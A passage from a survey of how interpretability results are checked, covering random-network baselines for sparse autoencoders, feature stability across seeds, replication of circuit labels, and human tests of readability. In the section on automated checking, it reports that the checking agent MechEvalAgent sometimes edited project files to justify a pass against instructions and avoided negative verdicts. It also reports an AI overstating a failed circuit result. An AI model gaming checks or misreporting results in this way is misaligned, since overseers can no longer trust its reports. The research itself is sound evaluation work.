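Random networks do much worse when researchers specify in advance what an autoencoder should find. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied models trained on the move lists of chess and Othello games. The lists never show the board, so a model has to work out where the pieces are. For each property on a list $\mathcal{G}$, such as "there is a knight on F3", the researchers looked for the feature $f_i$ that detects it best. They called the average result coverage:

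$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t,\,i} F_1(f_i, t;\, g)$$

Here $t$ is the activation threshold above which a feature counts as firing. Coverage is 1 if every property has a feature that detects it perfectly. Heap and colleagues report that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess models than from models with random weights.

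They attribute the difference from language to the data. Rare words often correspond to distinct concepts, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare. The test probably matters too, because an automated label can describe any pattern, even a single token, whereas whether there is a knight on F3 usually depends on many moves.

Even here, part of the score requires little information about the position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a related measure from the chess study. This measure reconstructs the board from features that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire. The best autoencoders scored 0.85. At the first layer, where linear probes find little information about the board, the score was still 0.52 when it included pieces on their starting squares. Many pieces stay where they started for much of a game, so guessing that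 they haven't moved is often correct.

The drawback is that someone must write the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on researchers' preconceptions. A feature that matches a real chess concept is not counted if the concept is missing from the list.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

A null model can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. One fixed the decoder's directions at random values, another let them move only a limited distance from random starting points, and the third fixed the encoder so that each feature responded to a random direction. Training could still adjust everything else, including the features' activation thresholds in the third model.

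These results are for one type of autoencoder in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

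| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, which is too strong, though the baselines came surprisingly close. The baselines scored 0.87 against the fully trained autoencoders' 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did that well on both. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three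 training runs, so these comparisons may have missed some real differences.

The editing test could also show little difference between trained autoencoders and the baselines in two of the three settings. Its score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52.

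The most successful baseline is also only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to give a direction a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline is therefore closer to a constrained autoencoder than to a null model. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a concept, its probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and its editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

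The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels that describe when a feature fires, because the other two baselines still learn when to fire. GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features per autoencoder, then graded each label by using it to predict which texts made the feature fire, with equal numbers of firing and silent texts. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their starting points. With the random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Training the encoder apparently made features much easier to label, although a fair number of random features were easy to label too.

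Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore copy activations fairly well without finding the parts that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against autoencoders, and recommend reporting scores alongside those of random baselines.

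### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look significant.

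*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its simplest demonstration, activations in a randomly initialized BERT appeared to predict whether film reviews were positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes that kind of false positive, but it doesn't remove results that reflect real information in a random network. Random layers preserve some information about the words in a review, and those words reveal its sentiment.

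The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomized networks as well. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained network's score and $T_b$ the score of random network $b$ out of $B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to meet the usual 5% threshold.

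The researchers applied this test to linear probes. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings.

The third experiment, on the latitude and longitude of places, kept the learned embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomized the rest. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. If the null model had used random embeddings too, the network would have seemed to add geographic information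 that its learned embeddings already contained. Researchers need to say which null model they used, because the choice determines what the comparison measures.

### Rival explanations

The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions $q$ about the network the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error:

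$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

For the label "days of the week", the questions might be whether the component fires on each of 1,000 texts, and $D$ might be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Researchers should also report how uncertain the estimate is and which alternatives it rules out.

Beating a random network rules out only one alternative. The paper gives an example with two components, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. If we compare only inputs and outputs, A alone, B alone and both together all explain the behavior perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

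Interventions show which explanation is correct. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only B. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that mentions only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations, and the paper recommends reporting all those that still fit.

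One objection is that better interpretability methods would fix these failures without a new statistical framework. The paper replies that many fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical, and that researchers introduced them case by case. It also exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand.

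## Do published labels hold up when someone else checks them?

Comparing a score with a random network's score shows whether the score means anything, but someone has to check a particular label again to find out whether it is right. If one team publishes an SAE feature labeled "days of the week", another team could run the feature on new text, retrain the autoencoder from another seed and look for the feature there, or look for a similar feature in another language model.

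A failed check would mean something different in each case. If the feature also fires on football results in the new text, the label is wrong or incomplete. If the retrained autoencoder has no weekday feature, the label may still describe the original feature correctly, but the first autoencoder learned that feature partly by chance. If another model has no weekday feature, the two models may work differently.

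### The same component on new inputs

Published labels did badly on new inputs both in Huang and colleagues' audit of OpenAI's labels and in the case of BERT's neuron 221, whose meaning changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) rechecked labels for circuit components, most of them attention heads. An AI agent worked out again what each of the 143 components in six published circuit analyses does.

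The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and the list of components in the circuit. It could look up which tokens an attention head attends to and which next tokens the head's output makes more likely. It could also run interchange interventions, which replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. In each round, the agent proposed a few hypotheses and ran experiments to choose between them. It used about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups that seemed to do the same job.

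For each of the agent's descriptions, GPT-5 picked the closest published one. The agent's descriptions often matched the right group, but usually not for every component. Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of experimental results and had to answer in one go. This measure is lenient because GPT-5 had to choose a published description even if none fit well. One of the six circuits has only two groups, so a random choice there would be right half the time.

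Some of the disagreements came from problems with the published labels. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues described head 2.6 of the language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, and it gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

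Whether the label is wrong depends on how strictly one reads it. There are usually many earlier tokens a head could attend to, so one that attends to the previous token 42% of the time clearly favors it. "Often attends to the previous token" would be a fair label. But someone who used the published label to predict where the head attends would be wrong more than half the time. The label also came from a study of one narrow task, so it may fit that task better than ordinary text.

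A circuit in LLaMA-7B had a similar problem. The model is told which object is in which box and then has to name what one of the boxes contains. The published analysis labels a large group of heads "value fetchers", meaning that they retrieve the right object. Claude found several heads in this group that didn't do so consistently, both when it was free to design experiments and when it wasn't.

### A circuit the agent already knew

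The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because the answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. Researchers published the circuit for GPT-2 Small in 2022 and labeled its parts. For example, they called the attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence "name mover heads".

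Haklay and colleagues prompted Claude to describe this circuit without running any experiments. It listed individual heads by layer and number, along with their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. So when the agent produced a published label, it may have been repeating it from memory rather than rediscovering it, and the judge may have recognized the answer.

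Claude effectively knew the published answers, but this would have been easy to miss. While analyzing the heads, it never mentioned that it recognized the task, most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, and its answers weren't perfect. For the circuit about boxes, Claude didn't appear to remember the paper but could still guess a procedure much like the published one. Only a few circuits have been studied closely, and their tasks are simple enough that a good guess can be mistaken for a finding.

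To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers gradually corrupted its experimental results. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ went above 0.7, so Claude was using the experiments. If it were only reciting, its accuracy should have stayed the same even at $\alpha = 1$, where only noise remains. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly fell. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory there, or it may have seen the real pattern through the noise.

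### Swapping one head for another

Haklay and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't treat the published labels as the right answers. Their idea is that if two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it writes to the current token's list (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average of the two changes:

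$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the probabilities before and after the swap are identical. The researchers averaged over 40 prompts, then checked whether heads in the same group were closer to one another than to heads in other groups. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

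$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.25$ scores 0.2. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. Random groups usually score below zero, because $b$ always refers to whichever other group happens to be closest. These are the average scores for five of the six circuits:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
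|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Boxes and their contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored much better than random ones on every task, so the human researchers had found something real about which heads belong together. But their scores were low in absolute terms. On the colored objects task, a typical head was hardly closer to its own group than to the nearest other one. The agent's highest-scoring run out of 15 beat the published groups on three tasks, but choosing the run by its score makes the agent look better than it typically is.

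The swap test checks only how heads are grouped, so renaming the name movers "punctuation heads" wouldn't change the score. It could also give a correct label a low score, since two heads in different layers might do the same job on inputs in different formats, and swapping them would then break both. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

### Training the same method again

A label for an SAE feature is more useful if the feature reappears when someone retrains the autoencoder. Otherwise each team has to label its own dictionary, and nobody can check a label without the original autoencoder. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report how consistently features recur. They cite earlier work in which two autoencoders trained on the same data shared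 as few as 30% of their features.

They measure consistency by pairing each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, in whatever way makes the pairs most alike. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the directions of two paired features, $M$ is the set of pairs and $n$ is the number of pairs, the score is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i, b_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

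Each term in the average is 1 if the two directions lie on the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. With TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token, the average was about 0.80 on activations from a language model. This doesn't mean that 80% of the features recurred, because the average would be 0.80 if four-fifths of the features had perfect partners and the rest had none, but also if every feature had a partner about 37 degrees away.

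In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

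These shares depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. Each row here is for the same layer and dictionary size, with about 60 active features per token:

| Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

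In this comparison, the types of autoencoder that copied the activations more accurately had fewer stable features. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on artificial data with known directions, where TopK recovered the true directions better than a standard autoencoder (0.97 against 0.63). But they set the dictionary size and the number of active features to the correct values, which nobody knows for a real network. So researchers can't make their features recur just by choosing a particular type.

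Longer training helps only up to a point. With TopK, the unstable share fell early in training but was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Adding training data makes more difference when there is little to start with. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared their features with those of a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if the direction it reads from the activations and the direction it adds back both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference feature. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the shared portion rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. For a standard autoencoder, it rose from 28% to 47%.

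These figures don't isolate the effect of the seed, because the runs differed in their data. The runs may even have started from the same random weights. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example matched pairs, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be unlikely by chance among thousands of features. If the starting weights were the same, runs with different ones might share fewer features.

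### Which features come back

Unstable features tend to be about spelling. In the experiment on GPT-2, their automatically written labels mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features, and a "phrase" 4% of the time, compared with 32% for stable features. Unstable features also fired less than half as often as stable ones.

Unstable features also have less effect on the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the autoencoder's copy of the activations and ran the rest of GPT-2 on what was left. To allow for the difference in how often the features fire, they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged both the copy and GPT-2's predictions much more.

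The researchers found that unstable features lie in much the same region of the layer's space in every run, which suggests they aren't just noise. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features fit those of other runs nearly as well as they fit that run's own. Their explanation is that each run divides up the same region differently, much as two mapmakers can choose different pairs of perpendicular axes for a flat map and both locate every town correctly.

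One experiment tested whether crowding makes features unstable, using artificial data with 100 known directions, of which 80 were independent and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while features for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. So crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable. This doesn't prove that crowding is the cause in GPT-2, where the unstable features span a much larger space, with an effective dimension around 60% of the layer's.

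If the explanation is right, a label may accurately describe when an unstable feature fires and still mislead readers into thinking that the network has a separate part for that concept. Another run would have divided the same region into different concepts. The researchers suggest pooling the features from several runs and keeping those that recur most. After brief further training, an autoencoder that started from such features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

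### Does a good label score mean that a feature will recur?

In a trained network, label scores give some indication of which features are unstable. Stable features in GPT-2 had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many of them had perfect scores. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their labels alone, presumably because so many unstable features concern fragments of words.

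But when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could still get high scores, as in Heap and colleagues' random networks. The share of features that recurred after retraining fell sharply, so retraining detected a problem that the label scores missed. Ghosh and colleagues also found that more data consistently increased the share of recurring features but not the label scores. For one standard autoencoder, the label score was 0.70 with 5 million tokens and 0.71 with 500 million.

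What matters most for published labels is whether a feature that recurs would get the same label again. Song and colleagues report that pairs of features with more similar directions also have more similar labels. Ghosh and colleagues show what can happen when the match is poor:

| Similarity of the matched features | Label with 5 million tokens | Label with 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | The word "average" and statistical expressions | Mathematical formatting and LaTeX code |
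| 0.4–0.6 | Medical topics, particularly cancer | Mathematical expressions and code |
| 0.8–1.0 | Comparative adjectives, often before "than" or "as" | Comparative adjectives, often before "more" or "than" |

These three pairs were hand-picked, so they show only that a feature's best match can have an unrelated label. The middle row shows why a matched pair shouldn't automatically count as a successful replication.

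Even two features with similar directions may fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. The experiments used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five autoencoders from different seeds in each of three settings. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its match in another autoencoder, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

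$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, the value it takes when the second removal changes the output in exactly the same way but half as strongly. The pass rate was 12% in one layer of DINOv2, 41% in SigLIP, and 70% in a later DINOv2 layer with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used autoencoders with random directions, so the passes weren't due to chance.

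In the setting with the lowest failure rate, 41% of the pairs with closely matching directions still failed. A count based on directions alone, like those for GPT-2 and Gemma, may therefore overstate how many features do the same thing in another run. Li also wanted to know whether features that pass keep their names, but the available image annotations named too few features to tell.

### The same claim on another model

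In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat the main results of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download, because outsiders can't run Anthropic's autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. Other researchers had published an autoencoder for each of Llama's 32 layers, and OpenAI's o4-mini had already labeled their features.

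The basic results held up in a test on Llama. The researchers chose a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" as a counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but missed some specialist terms, such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". In sentences written with four degrees of relevance to coffee, its activation rose with each degree. Amplifying the feature changed the favorite drink Llama named from a margarita to coffee. Suppressing it kept the word "coffee" out of Llama's sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink from Brazil.

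Some labels for more abstract concepts also held up, including one for expressions of regret and one for phrases like "would have". Both features fired on text that fit their labels, and amplifying each one changed Llama's output as expected.

Other labels failed. A feature in layer 29 had nearly the same label as the first one, "references to coffee", but it fired on the letters "coff" in general, including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and had Llama continue a sentence about a funeral, it produced words like "casket" instead of "coffin", which confirmed that the feature concerns spelling, at least in part. A feature labeled "Morocco" similarly fired on other words containing "mor". Another, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography.

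A few test sentences with similar spellings would have revealed the errors about coffee and Morocco, and writing them took no special equipment.

Steering was also fragile. It worked best in the middle layers, while interventions in early layers made the output chaotic and those in late layers had little effect. The strength needed varied by feature, from 2 for the coffee feature to 15 for the "would have" feature. Ronge and colleagues also report that the effect depends on context and that features on similar themes are hard to tell apart.

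It is debatable how much these failures reveal about Anthropic's own labels, since they involve labels that a different model wrote for features of a smaller network. The study assumes that different models learn similar features, and that results on Llama therefore at least suggest what would happen with Claude. That assumption is reasonable for the method's general weaknesses, since any autoencoder could learn a feature for "coff" and any labeling model could mistake it for coffee. But results on Llama can't show that a particular label for Claude is wrong.

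Ronge and colleagues also say they lacked the resources for a representative test. They present examples instead, arguing that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use features in safety-critical systems. This is a fair reason not to trust every label, but the examples don't show how many labels are wrong.

### Having AI systems check the papers

Checking results by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which runs a project's code as well as reading its report. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects: ten written by humans, ten in which AI agents repeated known results, and ten in which AI agents explored open questions.

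More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. The projects include both human and AI work, so this isn't a failure rate for published papers. The figure also sounds worse than it is, because each project had to pass about ten checks, some of them minor, such as whether the code repeats itself. A project with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would have an 89% chance of failing at least one. MechEvalAgent also ran three times, and a failure in any run counted.

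The share of all checks passed is more informative. It was 78.9% for the human projects, 75.0% for the AI projects that repeated known results, and 75.7% for the AI projects that explored open questions. With only ten projects in each category, these differences are too small to show that one kind of work is better.

Human and AI projects often failed in different ways. One human project published the results of attacks on its method without the code for them, and another included a file that wouldn't open. In a project on the indirect-object circuit, an AI concluded that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it found scored −4.2% of the full model's score, worse than no circuit at all. Bai and colleagues suspect that the AI had memorized the published conclusion, which fits what Haklay and colleagues found when they asked Claude about the same circuit.

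Three of the researchers checked the same projects by hand, one person per project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems they found, plus 51 they had missed. But in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, and it tended to avoid negative verdicts. A project can also pass every code check even if the labels it reports are wrong.

Another way to check a claim is to give an AI system only the claim and let it design its own experiment. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanist* with claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. Their system, also called Mechanist, couldn't see the papers or their code. Human experts scored its work at 83% to 92% on four aspects, from its use of data to its analysis of the results. These scores were about 9 to 13 points higher than those of the coding agent Claude Code.

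These scores are for the AI's experiments, not the human papers. An experiment that contradicted the original claim could still score well if the system explained the discrepancy plausibly. The results therefore show that AI systems can carry out this kind of check fairly competently, but they don't show how many of the 16 claims held up, which would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the published work.

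### Which labels anyone has rechecked

No one has yet measured how often published labels fail in general. The retraining studies cover many thousands of features, but they mostly compare directions or effects, and only a few look at labels. The studies that recheck labels are small. Haklay and colleagues covered 143 components, and Ronge and colleagues discuss only a handful of features in detail, out of roughly a million in the 32 autoencoders.

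The labels that were checked are not a random sample of published labels. The six circuits are among the best studied in the field, so their labels have probably had more scrutiny than most. Haklay and colleagues tested head 2.6 more widely because the agent had disagreed with its label. Ronge and colleagues picked some features because they worked well and others because they didn't. Huang and colleagues sampled at random, but only from the labels that OpenAI's method had scored highest. These choices bias the record in different directions, by unknown amounts.

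If researchers drew 400 random labels from a public database such as Neuronpedia and tested each on new text, including near misses like "coffin", they could estimate the failure rate to within about five percentage points with fairly little effort.

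## Understandable to whom, and by what standard?

A component can pass one test and fail another, so whoever calls it understandable has to choose which test to use. Some researchers rely on human judgment. Others look at whether an explanation predicts correctly, what the component does in the network, or what somebody needs the explanation for.

### Human judgment

The case for human judgment is that calling a decomposition "understandable" makes a claim about people. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, call interpretability "intrinsically a human property" and conclude that measuring it requires human participants.

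The main objection is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to describe features of six vision models in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68. Yet people agreed least in their descriptions of DINOv2's features and were worst at predicting where those features would fire in a new image. One reply is that this is a reason to test people's understanding instead of asking them about it.

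Tests can also mislead. In the two-choice task that Zimmermann and colleagues used on image classifiers, participants can sometimes rule out the wrong image without knowing what the component detects. To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating reference images with moderately activating ones that carried almost no information. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, but participants were right 60.0% of the time for the classifier ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study, at 83% compared with 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23.

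It also matters who takes the test. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) cites Zhou and Danks's view that a model is interpretable only for a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people its decisions affect. Lay raters lack specialist knowledge, experts can't stand in for everyone else, and interpretability researchers are often judging their own work.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This minimal standard seems right for deciding whether humans could understand a component at all. But if a hospital relies on a label to check a diagnostic model, the hospital's own clinicians need to understand that label.

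### Do models that see more like people have more readable features?

If readability depends on people, making a network's perception more human might make its features easier to read. Two experiments from 2026 tested this on SAE features of vision models. Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature and nine photographs with heatmaps showing where the feature fires. They then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new photograph.

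Let $p$ be the share of the photograph where the feature is less active than at the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ the share where it is less active than average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, which counts as chance. If 70% of the photograph has below-average activation and the clicked spot has higher activation than 95% of the photograph, the score is about 0.92.

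Colin, Oliver and Serre compared DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to match people's judgments of which images look alike. In answers from 119 participants, the median score was 71.2% for DINOv2, 78.1% for DINOv3 and 86.8% for the fine-tuned version, significantly better than both others. The fine-tuning also cut DINOv2's accuracy at classifying images from 84% to 77%.

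The six-model study analyzed about 13,400 answers from 377 people, some of whom clicked while others wrote descriptions. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the clicking part, reports how often each model matched people's judgments about which images are alike. These judgments can be fine-grained, about small visual differences, or coarse-grained, about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass.

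| Model | Click score | Confidence (1–5) | Fine-grained agreement | Coarse-grained agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3% | 3.43 | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86% | 3.61 | 83.9% | 50.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71% | 3.68 | 86.8% | 41.9% |
| DINOv3 | 80% | 3.41 | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 3.51 | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 3.38 | 85.1% | 40.8% |

Click scores correlated at 0.84 with coarse-grained agreement and at −0.41 with fine-grained agreement, though the second figure could easily be chance. The strongest correlation, 0.91, was with how concentrated a feature's activation is in one part of the image. These figures come from only six models, and the researchers tested 27 correlations across their measures. Six were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would be expected to produce one or two.

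The two experiments seem to conflict, because the fine-tuning that helped DINOv2 used fine-grained judgments. But the six models hardly differ in fine-grained agreement, ranging from 83.5% to 87.8%, while the fine-tuned DINOv2 reached 95.5%. Fine-tuning also made DINOv2's features more concentrated, which may be what helped. The click test could favor concentrated features, since someone might perfectly understand a feature for blurry photographs and have nowhere in particular to click. However, agreement between people's written descriptions, which involves no clicking, also correlated with concentration, at 0.82.

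The improvement is less impressive given the results of ViT-B, an ordinary classifier trained on labeled images. It scored about as well as the fine-tuned DINOv2 and was slightly more accurate, without training on human similarity judgments.

### Concepts without words

People may also fail to understand a component because it represents something they have no concept of. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that the move may have been based on a general idea that people still don't understand. They argue for coining new words for such concepts. As evidence that people can learn the concepts, they cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four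 grandmasters who had all won world titles.

A new word could also keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches the human one, which a familiar word encourages. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that the neuron probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They also added new words to a language model's vocabulary by training only the words' embeddings. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, another controlled their variety, and a third stood for what the model treats as a good answer.

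One objection to coining new words is that a longer description in existing words would do. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people could also manage without the word "house", but they would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat".

A harder objection is that ordinary language is too vague to specify what a component does. The label "sentiment" leaves unclear whether sarcastic praise counts as positive, but the neuron it describes has a definite activation on every sarcastic sentence. A new word would be vague too, because people have to learn it from examples or from a definition in existing words. Its embedding is exact, but people can't read it. Hewitt and colleagues regard some vagueness as useful, since a word that fits only one exact situation would rarely apply. A vague word is fine for discussing a component, but someone who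 wants to set off an alarm whenever the component fires needs the borderline cases settled, and test examples would do that better than any word.

### Prediction

Judging a label by how well it helps people predict avoids relying on anyone's feeling of understanding. If people can use a label to tell which new inputs will make a component fire, the label is informative even if they find it ugly or strange. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. By "reproducible" they mean that an interpretation should give the same result when repeated and also hold on inputs unlike the ones that suggested it.

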